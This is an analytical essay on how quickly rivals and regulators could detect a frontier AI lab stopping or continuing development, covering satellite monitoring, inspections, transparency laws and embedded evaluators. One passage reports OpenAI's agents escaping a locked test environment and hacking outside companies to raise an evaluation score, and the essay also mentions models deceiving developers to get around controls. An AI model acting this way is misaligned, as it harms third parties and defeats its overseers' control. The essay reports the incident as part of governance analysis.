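A release also lags the progress it reveals. Fudenberg and Koh cite METR's frontier risk report as evidence of this gap between internal and public models. The report covered AI agents that companies were using internally in February and March 2026, and METR published it on 19 May, seven weeks after that period ended.

Other dates from 2026 give similar lags. METR evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March (The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*), and Anthropic announced the model in April. Anyone relying on public news would have been at least a few weeks behind. The full lag was longer, because the model must have existed before METR tested it.

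Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered the models it had on 15 July, so the company's own account came out two to seven weeks later. An independent check, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), came out on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. If an agreement had been tied to that threshold, rivals would have learned of a possible crossing almost four months late.

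Reports that arrive quickly may also be imprecise. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. It estimated the early Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The top of that interval is about 6.5 times the bottom, or 2.7 doublings, which is nearly ten months of progress at METR's latest estimate of one doubling every 3.6 months. A rival that heard the result on the same day would still not have known how far ahead the model was. METR has since added harder tasks, which should help, though Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that measurement is still becoming more difficult.

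### What satellites can see

Large data centres are hard to hide and visible long before anyone uses them. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the time from empty land to operation at under two years for the largest sites. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) puts the time from construction to operation at just over a year to about 3.6 years. Observers therefore get a warning before this kind of milestone is reached, so the detection lag is negative.

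Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, runs an open database of AI data centres and describes in its *Methodology* how it identifies them and estimates their size. Researchers look for sites in news reports, permits and satellite images. They recognise a modern AI data centre by its cooling equipment, backup generators and nearby electrical substation. They then count the cooling units and fans, estimate how much heat these can remove, and use that to estimate the power of the computers inside. At a Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure implied by a permit.

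Most estimates are less exact. Epoch AI expects its figure for a site's computing power use to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. Its researchers once mistook condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

Incomplete coverage is a more serious limit. On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the database included 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. Data centres below 100 megawatts are easy to miss, and together they may hold a lot of computing power. Some Amazon buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, though each can house tens of thousands of AI chips. Even when outsiders can observe a site perfectly, they often don't know who uses it, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent capacity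 from others under secret terms.

None of this would reveal a stop quickly. A firm that stopped developing new models would keep selling the ones it had, as firms do in the stopping game, so its data centres would still run hot and draw power. It might even finish buildings already under construction to serve more customers. Satellites can show how much computing a firm might use, but not whether it is training a new model or running an old one.

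Rivals already have some of this information. According to FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the research firm SemiAnalysis also uses satellite images to model data centres and sells the results to companies. So competing labs might learn less from an official satellite programme than governments and the public would.

### What an inspector could check

A firm that stops has a strong motive to help its rivals find out. In the constant-hazard example, stopping first is worth about twice as much if rivals take a week on average to find out as if they take a year. The firm would therefore gain a lot by letting inspectors in, but it has to prove that it isn't continuing development somewhere else.

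**Compute records** are accounts of how a lab uses its chips. An inspector could compare the number of chips a lab owns or rents with the work it reports, such as answering customers' questions. If a large amount of computing is unexplained, the lab may be training a model in secret. The comparison could reveal this within weeks if labs kept their records in a standard form. But if its records could be off by 5%, a lab with 100,000 chips could hide 5,000 of them, which could do as much work in 20 months as all 100,000 do in one month.

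**Chip-level reporting** would have the chips, or devices attached to them, record their own activity, so that inspectors wouldn't need to trust the lab's accounts. In principle, a monitor could learn of a new training run within hours. The weak point is tampering. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests security cameras at data centres to help prevent anyone from diverting chips or tampering with them or the monitoring equipment. It also discusses tracking chip custody, which would help show whether any had gone missing between the factory and a declared site.

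**Site inspections** can establish whether a building holds what its owner declares. The method described in the same work comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check the design of nuclear facilities. Inspectors could similarly check AI data centres for hidden rooms with undeclared chips. They could use suspicious satellite or infrared images to decide where else to look.

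Confirming a stop by inspection takes longer than catching a violation. Suppose a lab has ten sites and inspectors visit each at random, once a month on average. If the lab is openly training a model at one of them, inspectors find it after an average of one month. But they need an average of 2.9 months to visit all ten sites, which they must do before they can report that none is active. Visiting every site once each calendar month, on unpredictable days, would limit the wait to two months, since a site visited early in one month might not be visited again until the end of the next. A lab could still evade inspectors by moving its work between sites, unless they also left monitoring equipment in place between visits.

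**Human sources** include whistleblowers, spies and interviews with staff. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates them as highly feasible, with a time of less than a year. They can also reveal intentions, which power monitoring cannot. If a lab disbanded its research teams, as Fudenberg and Koh imagine, hundreds of people would know within days.

Some of these methods have been tested much more than others. Epoch AI has compared its estimates with known values at working data centres. For the other methods, the 2025 work consists mainly of proposals and feasibility judgements, and we can't determine from these how soon an inspector would notice that a frontier lab had stopped or resumed training.

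METR's work at Anthropic is a partial trial of inspection with deep access. METR did the work between August and October 2026 and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", but METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. Publishing the conclusions without that evidence may be roughly the right approach for a race in which detailed news of a rival's progress is dangerous, but rivals then have to trust METR's judgement. Anthropic also invited METR in, whereas treaty inspectors would sometimes face a lab that wanted to mislead them.

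### Progress that leaves little trace

Most of these methods track chips and buildings, so they work less well if a developer needs fewer of either. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, and that each year chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt as the year before. At that rate, the same computing power would need about 51 megawatts two years later, well inside the range that Epoch AI says it can miss.

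Better algorithms also make detection harder. Suppose, for illustration, that they halve the computing needed for a given capability each year. Together with the gain in efficiency, this would cut the power needed from 130 megawatts to about 13 in two years. The 2025 work counts roughly 500 data centres in the world with more than 10 megawatts, so a secret project of that size would have many similar sites to hide among. A monitor that kept the same threshold for suspicion would miss more projects every year.

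Developers can also spread a training run over many small sites, for example by splitting the original 130 megawatts into 13 sites of 10 megawatts each. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that growing success with decentralised training weakens methods for finding hidden clusters, but says that whistleblowers and chip custody should remain useful because neither depends on finding one large building.

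Some progress involves no new computing. According to AP (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly in November 2026 as a year earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as about 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025, and reports that AI doing research probably accounts for most of the increase. An observer counting data centres could not have separated AI's contribution from the effect of more chips.

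Using AI systems to do research may also weaken the human sources that work best against distributed training. Suppose each person who knows about a secret project has a 2% chance of reporting it in any year. If 100 people know, the chance that someone reports it within a year is 87%, and the average wait is about six months. If AI systems do most of the work and only ten people know, the chance drops to 18% and the average wait rises to about five years. The 2% is invented, but at any fixed rate per person, cutting the number of people who know by a factor of ten makes the average wait ten times as long.

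### When the signal is wrong

Fudenberg and Koh's model has no false alarms, but in practice evidence of a stop would often be misleading. Epoch AI's satellite images show that Microsoft paused construction of the second phase of its Wisconsin site in January 2025. Epoch AI interprets this as a delay to the project, but someone hoping for signs of a wider slowdown might have taken it as one. Evidence of secret activity can also mislead. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cautions that methods for detecting underground construction may not be enough on their own to show whether it is for a data centre.

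Requiring confirmation reduces errors but lengthens the detection lag. Suppose a monitor reviews a lab every month and reports that it has stopped in 90% of months when it has and in 5% of months when it hasn't. If the initial probability of a stop is 10%, one positive report raises it to 67%, and a second, a month later, raises it to 97%. This assumes that the errors are independent. If a chip shortage made a lab look idle, it would probably look idle the next month too, and the second report would add little evidence.

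Past the frozen-rival ceiling, an honest mistake may do less harm than one would expect. Suppose a false report convinces firm 1 that firm 2 has stopped, so firm 1 stops. When firm 2 learns, correctly, that firm 1 has stopped, it wants to stop too. The race ends, though firm 1 has fallen somewhat behind. But if firm 2 is a type that never stops, firm 1 has given up the race without getting firm 2 to stop.

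Deliberate deception is more worrying. Before the ceiling, a firm profits by continuing after its rival has stopped, so it would gain by faking a stop if the rival might then stop too. Firms that know this will discount any sign of a stop that is easy to fake, such as a gap between releases or a public promise. Selling chips or dismissing a research team is more convincing because it costs the firm more, although the firm might still rehire the team or rent other chips. An agreement would probably work best if it relied on evidence that is hard to fake, even if that evidence takes longer to collect.

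### Why the same lag costs more over time

A lag measured in months hides more progress when progress is faster. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks double every 3.6 months. A lag of L months therefore hides growth by a factor of

2^(L/3.6)

This is 1.8 for a three-month lag. Cotra describes the pace from 2019 to 2025 as a little less than two doublings a year, which is roughly one every seven months. The table compares the two.

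| Lag | Growth hidden, doubling every 7 months | Growth hidden, doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 1.1-fold | 1.2-fold |
| Three months | 1.3-fold | 1.8-fold |
| Six months | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold |
| One year | 3.3-fold | 10-fold |

A monitor that took three months to report at the older pace of growth would now have to report in about six weeks to let no more growth go undetected than before. The 113 days between Anthropic's July models and METR's review are slightly longer than one doubling time.

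METR's doubling time is more certain than what it implies about AI ability. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for errors in the human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. A change of that size would put the growth hidden by a three-month lag between 1.7-fold and 1.9-fold. But equal multiples of task length need not be equal steps in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

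Tests may also exaggerate how quickly AI is improving at real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data from inside two labs. The extrapolated length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew far more slowly than the trend from June to October 2026. If Naam is right, a three-month lag hides less useful progress than 1.8-fold growth suggests. METR's assessment at Anthropic is some evidence against this, since it found a large increase in the pace of development itself.

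In the stopping game, the same detection delay allows more risk when firms develop faster. Suppose they develop twice as fast, so that in each calendar year their profits and the hazard rate respond to twice as much new technology. In the constant-hazard example, α, β and λ all double. If news of a stop arrives after a week on average, the exact version of the bound on overshoot stays at 19 days, but firms make twice as much dangerous progress in that time. The highest chance of disaster the bound allows therefore rises from 5% to 10%. Detection would have to be about twice as fast to bring it back to 5%.

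### Plausible lags today

The following ranges are rough. Only those for data centres, releases and internal models rest mainly on observed dates.

| Event | Best evidence | Plausible lag |
|---|---|---|
| A large new data centre | Satellite images and permits | Usually visible a year or more before it opens |
| A public release | The release itself | None |
| A stronger internal model | Company reports, outside evaluations or its release | One to four months |
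| Faster research inside a lab | An assessment with access to internal data | One to three months, or much longer without access |
| A hidden project | Whistleblowers, spies and missing chips | Six months to several years |
| A stop that the lab opens to inspection | Visits to every site, chip records and interviews | One to three months once inspectors are in place |
| A stop that outsiders infer from silence | Missing releases | Five to 13 months, or never |

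Permanent evaluators inside the labs could shorten several of these lags. The lag for internal models, one to four months, matters most for an agreement to slow down. It is short enough for pacing to hold in the earlier example at a hazard of 0.05 a year, where the limit was seven and a half months, but it may be too long at 0.03, where the limit was 50 days.

Detecting a stop takes a long time by the standards of the stopping game. In the constant-hazard example, if news of a stop took three months on average to arrive, even the exact bound would allow an expected overshoot of eight months. If it took six months on average, which is near the short end for inferring a stop from a rival's silence, the bound would allow an expected overshoot of 16 months and a chance of disaster of up to 74%.

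## Which transparency rules would shorten the lag?

A law can require developers to report what outsiders now have to infer. To change the course of a race, it must cover work inside the lab as well as releases, bind every developer that could take the lead, and get reports quickly to the rivals whose decisions depend on them. California, New York and the European Union have passed transparency laws for frontier AI, and members of Congress have proposed another. These rules set fairly short deadlines, but most of the reports never reach a rival, and none of the rules requires a developer to report that it has stopped.

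### What developers must tell governments

California's duties come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. New York's RAISE Act took its current form in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The main federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It has three sponsors from each party and went to two House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

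All three apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The EU's AI Act (2024) sets its threshold for the largest models at 10²⁵. A voluntary code of practice (2025) describes how companies can comply with the EU rules.

| Rule | Reports on work inside the lab | Deadline for reporting an incident | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Summary of internal-use risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
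| New York, RAISE Act | The same, but the state must agree to any other schedule | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU, AI Act and code | Notice within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the threshold | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | European Commission |
| Federal bill, FRONTIER Act | Summary every three months or on an agreed schedule, plus an outside verifier's report at least every six months | 72 hours | An under secretary of commerce, and state attorneys general who opt in |

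The three American texts shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident puts life at imminent risk, and that report goes to the police or another suitable authority. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds a similar spread of deadlines across the frameworks it examined.

Developers must also publish a report on each new model when they release it. California and New York require identical reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. These reports give rivals more detail about a model but no earlier warning, since everyone can see the release. If a developer gave a model to selected partners in confidence for security reasons, the FRONTIER Act would even let it send the report to the under secretary and withhold it from the public until a wider release.

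The EU's notification duty comes closest to an early warning. Labs plan large training runs well in advance, so a lab often knows before training ends that a model will cross the threshold, and it has two weeks from then to notify. But the Act's duties apply to models placed on the EU market, and a model kept for a lab's own research can fall outside them. That exception could cover the systems that matter most in a race, if labs use their best models to build the next ones.

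### Reports that stop at the regulator

California exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from its public records law, and requires officials to limit access to the summaries to staff who need them. From January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services will send legislators an annual report with anonymised totals. Similar reports are planned from 2028 in New York and under the FRONTIER Act. A rival might therefore learn a year late that some lab had an incident, without learning which lab.

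The California Legislature justified this secrecy by finding that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Those risks are a good reason to hide how a model escaped its controls, but they give little reason to hide whether a lab is still training.

The EU is more open in one respect, because the Commission must publish and update a list of the largest models, subject to trade-secret protection. Rivals can learn from the list that a model exists, but not how capable it is or whether its developer has begun another.

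If regulators did pass reports to rivals on the day they arrived, quarterly reports might be frequent enough to support an agreement to slow down. A cheat would start just after filing a report and have up to three months before the next one. In the earlier pacing example, three months is within the limit of seven and a half months at a hazard of 0.05 a year, but exceeds the 50-day limit at 0.03. Six-monthly reports from a verifier would meet the limit at 0.05 only if the verifier took less than about six weeks to write them.

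The contents of labs' summaries would also have to change. The summaries cover a lab's assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and a lab could honestly report low risk while developing at full speed.

A stop is simpler to report. Suppose each developer had to notify its rivals when it ended frontier development, and the notice took, on average, as long as current law allows for reporting an incident. In the constant-hazard example, the exact bound on expected overshoot past the frozen-rival ceiling would be 40 days under California's 15-day deadline and eight days under New York's 72-hour deadline. These figures assume that rivals believe the notice, which they would have little reason to do without an independent check.

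### A pause that nobody had to report

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that a breach by the company's own AI agents forced it to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that the agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation.

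Outsiders learned of the pause because Altman chose to mention it. Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act would have required OpenAI to report when the pause began or ended. A rival that wanted to respond would have had to trust Altman's account and guess how long the pause would last.

Even the escape may fall outside California's rules. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model also qualifies, but only if the model deceives its developer to get around controls and does so in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York uses the same definitions. The FRONTIER Act drops the injury requirement, so a comparable escape would probably trigger its 72-hour deadline. For an early warning, dropping that requirement matters more than whether the deadline is three days or 15.

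### Developers outside the rules

Only larger companies have to report on internal use. California and New York apply this duty to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The FRONTIER Act sets a lower revenue threshold, $50 million over three years, but covers only developers that also spend at least $1 billion on AI development. A well-funded lab that sells nothing would therefore be exempt under all three, although it may be the hardest kind of lab for outsiders to observe. It would still have to report incidents.

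The federal bill's coverage could also shrink, because the under secretary can raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending but not lower them. If better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given capability each year, matching a 2026 model that needed 2 × 10²⁶ operations would take only half the threshold amount in 2028. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year, and it can recommend lower thresholds.

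State penalties are small. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. New York can charge $3 million for a repeat violation. In the pacing example at a hazard of 0.05, a firm that cheated for as long as the agreement could withstand earned about a third more than in a level race, so fines of this size would hardly deter it. The FRONTIER Act would allow $1 million a day, or $365 million over a year. The EU can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

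Whistleblowers could expose a company that ignores its duties, but SB 53's new protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents, and only when they report to officials or to certain people inside the company. A researcher on the training team who wanted to warn the public would have to rely on other laws.

### Putting a pause into a binding document

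The state laws do contain one tool that rivals could use. Each large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

A lab could promise in its framework to stop training at a stated level of capability, or to match a pause by its rivals. Breaking that promise, or making a materially false statement about keeping it, would then violate the law. If the lab openly withdrew the promise, rivals would learn of it within 30 days, which is fast enough even for the 50-day limit in the pacing example. A secret breach could still go unnoticed for much longer, and the fines are too low to make the promise very credible. But this approach needs no new statute and no contract between competitors.

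New York could probably go further by regulation. Large developers need a current disclosure statement to develop a frontier model in the state, and the statement must contain whatever information the new office requires. They must renew it whenever that information changes materially. If the office asked whether a company was training a frontier model, a decision to stop would count as a material change. The office also has the power to consider additional publication requirements that serve safety and transparency, so it might be able to publish the answer. Companies could challenge such a rule in court, and the penalty for leaving false information in a disclosure statement is only $1,000 a day.

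### What a federal law would replace

The FRONTIER Act would remove that option by barring states from imposing their own requirements for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the Act targets.

In exchange, the largest developers would have to hire a government-licensed verifier. Verifiers would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and would send each report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary of commerce. The verifiers' reports would be much stronger evidence than a lab's summary of its own assessments.

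It would also take a long time to arrive. The under secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules, developers have a year after the first licence to hire a verifier, and the first report could come six months after that. Even if the first licence came as soon as the rules were ready, the reports might start two years after the bill became law. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of software tasks that AI can complete would have grown about a hundredfold by then.

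The secretary could act sooner than that in an emergency by suspending a developer's work on a model or the model's internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on a new finding of danger. Trahan's office puts the penalty for violations at up to $10 million a day. Rivals who heard about such an order could believe that the developer had stopped. But the order would apply to only one developer's model, and rivals who knew it might expire in 90 days would have little reason to stop too.

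*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the bill does not tie its override of state laws to the new federal duties. If a court struck down the federal transparency rules, the override would remain, and neither level of government could require the reports. Adding one sentence to the bill linking the two would fix this.

Another proposal, a June draft, would have overridden state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but only for three years (Roll Call, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on developers, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The power to block a model could prevent a dangerous release, but it would help rivals pace each other only if the government also saw models before release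 and shared some of what it learned.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Voluntary arrangements now give outsiders more access to the labs than any of these laws do. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

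OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

A lab that has stopped would have no reason to use its right to ask for a delay, because it wants its rivals to know quickly, but a lab that is breaking an agreement to slow down gains from every extra week. If an evaluator took 30 days to detect the breach and then agreed to a 30-day delay, the total of 60 days would exceed the 50-day limit in the pacing example. An agreement should therefore let a lab ask for time to protect details, but not to postpone the finding of a breach.

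These schemes cover internal work and can inform rivals through published reports. Their main weakness is that they bind only companies that choose them. A lab could also end the arrangement, although its rivals would probably treat that as a warning.

Transparency arrangements between governments are less developed. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Each government chooses what to send through such a channel. It could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't show either side whether the other's labs have slowed down. When Presidents Trump and Xi met again in November, Trump said they agreed that "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a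 new front*).

### What the proposals to slow down say about checking

In "Pacing the Frontier", their one-sentence statement of July 2026, the employees ask for tools to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* describes the goal as a verifiable brake. The statement does not specify who would check or what they would look for. Automated development is also harder to check, because automated research leaves few traces.

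Amodei's "We must pace the frontier", published in September, argues for slowing down so that safety research and institutions can catch up. His plan to place outside evaluators in every frontier lab addresses more specifically how to check on the labs. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is a first version of this plan. It would work best if the evaluators could compare labs, because an evaluator who sees only one company can report how fast it is moving but can't tell its managers whether the others are keeping pace.

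Some critics think slowing down would just let a rival press ahead. Fudenberg and Koh trace versions of this argument to Andreessen, Aschenbrenner and Cowen, and answer that rivals who share an interest in avoiding disaster can also restrain each other. That answer depends on how soon each side would discover cheating, so the critics have a strong case wherever checking is slow, as it would be today between the United States and China. The same paper cites Doctorow and Horowitz for the worry that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. Better verification does not settle this, because a slowdown that every firm respects could still keep newcomers out.

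### The price of being watched

Transparency meant to slow the race can speed it up by helping rivals copy a method or see that they are close enough to catch up. Every American text described above allows developers to redact trade secrets from what they publish. The FRONTIER Act also requires them to give the under secretary the full version. This is a reasonable compromise for a regulator, but rivals can still see whatever developers don't redact.

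**Security** is a harder problem between states. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that monitoring must reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the state being watched. In many arms races, no level of monitoring does both. They find this trade-off in Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, great-power rivalry between the world wars, and the Cold War. An inspector who can confirm that a data centre is idle may also learn how to sabotage it or steal the models stored there. The FRONTIER Act addresses a domestic version of the problem by letting labs restrict note-taking and require auditors to read documents on site. Those precautions would reassure a lab that trusted its auditor, but probably not a government facing inspectors from a hostile power.

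Competition law is an obstacle because rivals that agree to develop less look like a cartel. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, part of the gain from stopping on the best common date does come from weaker competition, since each firm avoids losing business to the other's better products. The case for stopping is stronger past the frozen-rival ceiling, where a firm would stop even if it could still take business from a rival that had stopped developing. But a competition authority could not observe where the ceiling was, and would have to judge whether the companies were using safety as an excuse.

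Sharing information is legally safer than agreeing to stop, but it is not always safe. In 1996 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issued guidance for health care that protected some surveys of prices and wages if a third party ran them, at least five providers took part and the data were more than three months old. The Justice Department withdrew the guidance in 2023. Even the old guidance would not have suited a slowdown, which needs recent information about identified companies.

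Congress has already passed a law that lets companies share information on cyber threats without antitrust liability, though Roll Call reports that political objections have held up its long-term renewal. A similar exception for news of a stop could be very narrow, since it would not need to cover prices, customers or product plans.

**Protection of incumbents** depends partly on who pays. New York will charge the cost of its new office to large developers, and smaller ones are exempt from the most demanding duties. In the stopping game, only the leader's progress adds risk, so exempting a newcomer adds little danger while it remains behind the frontier. The exemption becomes dangerous when the leaders stop and the newcomer catches up. A rule could therefore apply to companies as they approach the frontier and leave others free to compete in selling systems that already exist.

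### Would one word be enough?

A trusted intermediary could avoid some of these drawbacks by inspecting a lab's records privately and telling rivals only whether the lab has stopped. METR, which now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, would be an obvious candidate if each company let it report to the other.

Such a report would reveal little beyond the date of the stop, so it would need almost no redaction and could be published quickly. If resident evaluators could confirm a stop within a week on average, the exact bound in the constant-hazard example would be 19 days. Confirming stops that quickly would require continuous access, since inspectors who have to travel to every site may need one to three months.

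Someone would first have to define "stopped". A lab that has ended large training runs may still improve its existing models, test new algorithms on small ones or let AI agents continue the research. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning towards a model's total computing power, which is a useful start, but a definition based on computing power alone would miss gains from better algorithms. The intermediary would also need a third answer, "unable to confirm", for a lab that restricted the intermediary's access. Otherwise a lab could block an unfavourable report by refusing to cooperate.

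A one-word report from the intermediary would be less useful for an agreement to slow down. The intermediary would have to report whether a lab was within the agreed pace, which requires measuring progress as well as activity. With estimates as uncertain as METR's for the early Claude Mythos Preview, two honest evaluators could easily disagree about whether a lab near the limit had exceeded it.

The intermediary would become the security risk instead, because it would hold sensitive information about several labs and be an attractive target for spies. Evaluators could reduce that risk by working on each lab's premises and leaving with only the answer. This seems workable between American companies, but China and the United States would first have to agree on evaluators whom both would admit to their most sensitive sites.

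A private intermediary would not remove the competition problem either, because companies can collude through a third party. A safer approach would be for a law to require the report and a regulator to publish it to everyone at once, so that newcomers and customers learn as much as the leading labs. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would already have most of the access they need. Congress would have to add a duty to report promptly when frontier development stops or resumes, let the under secretary publish the reports, and extend the requirement to well-funded labs with no revenue.
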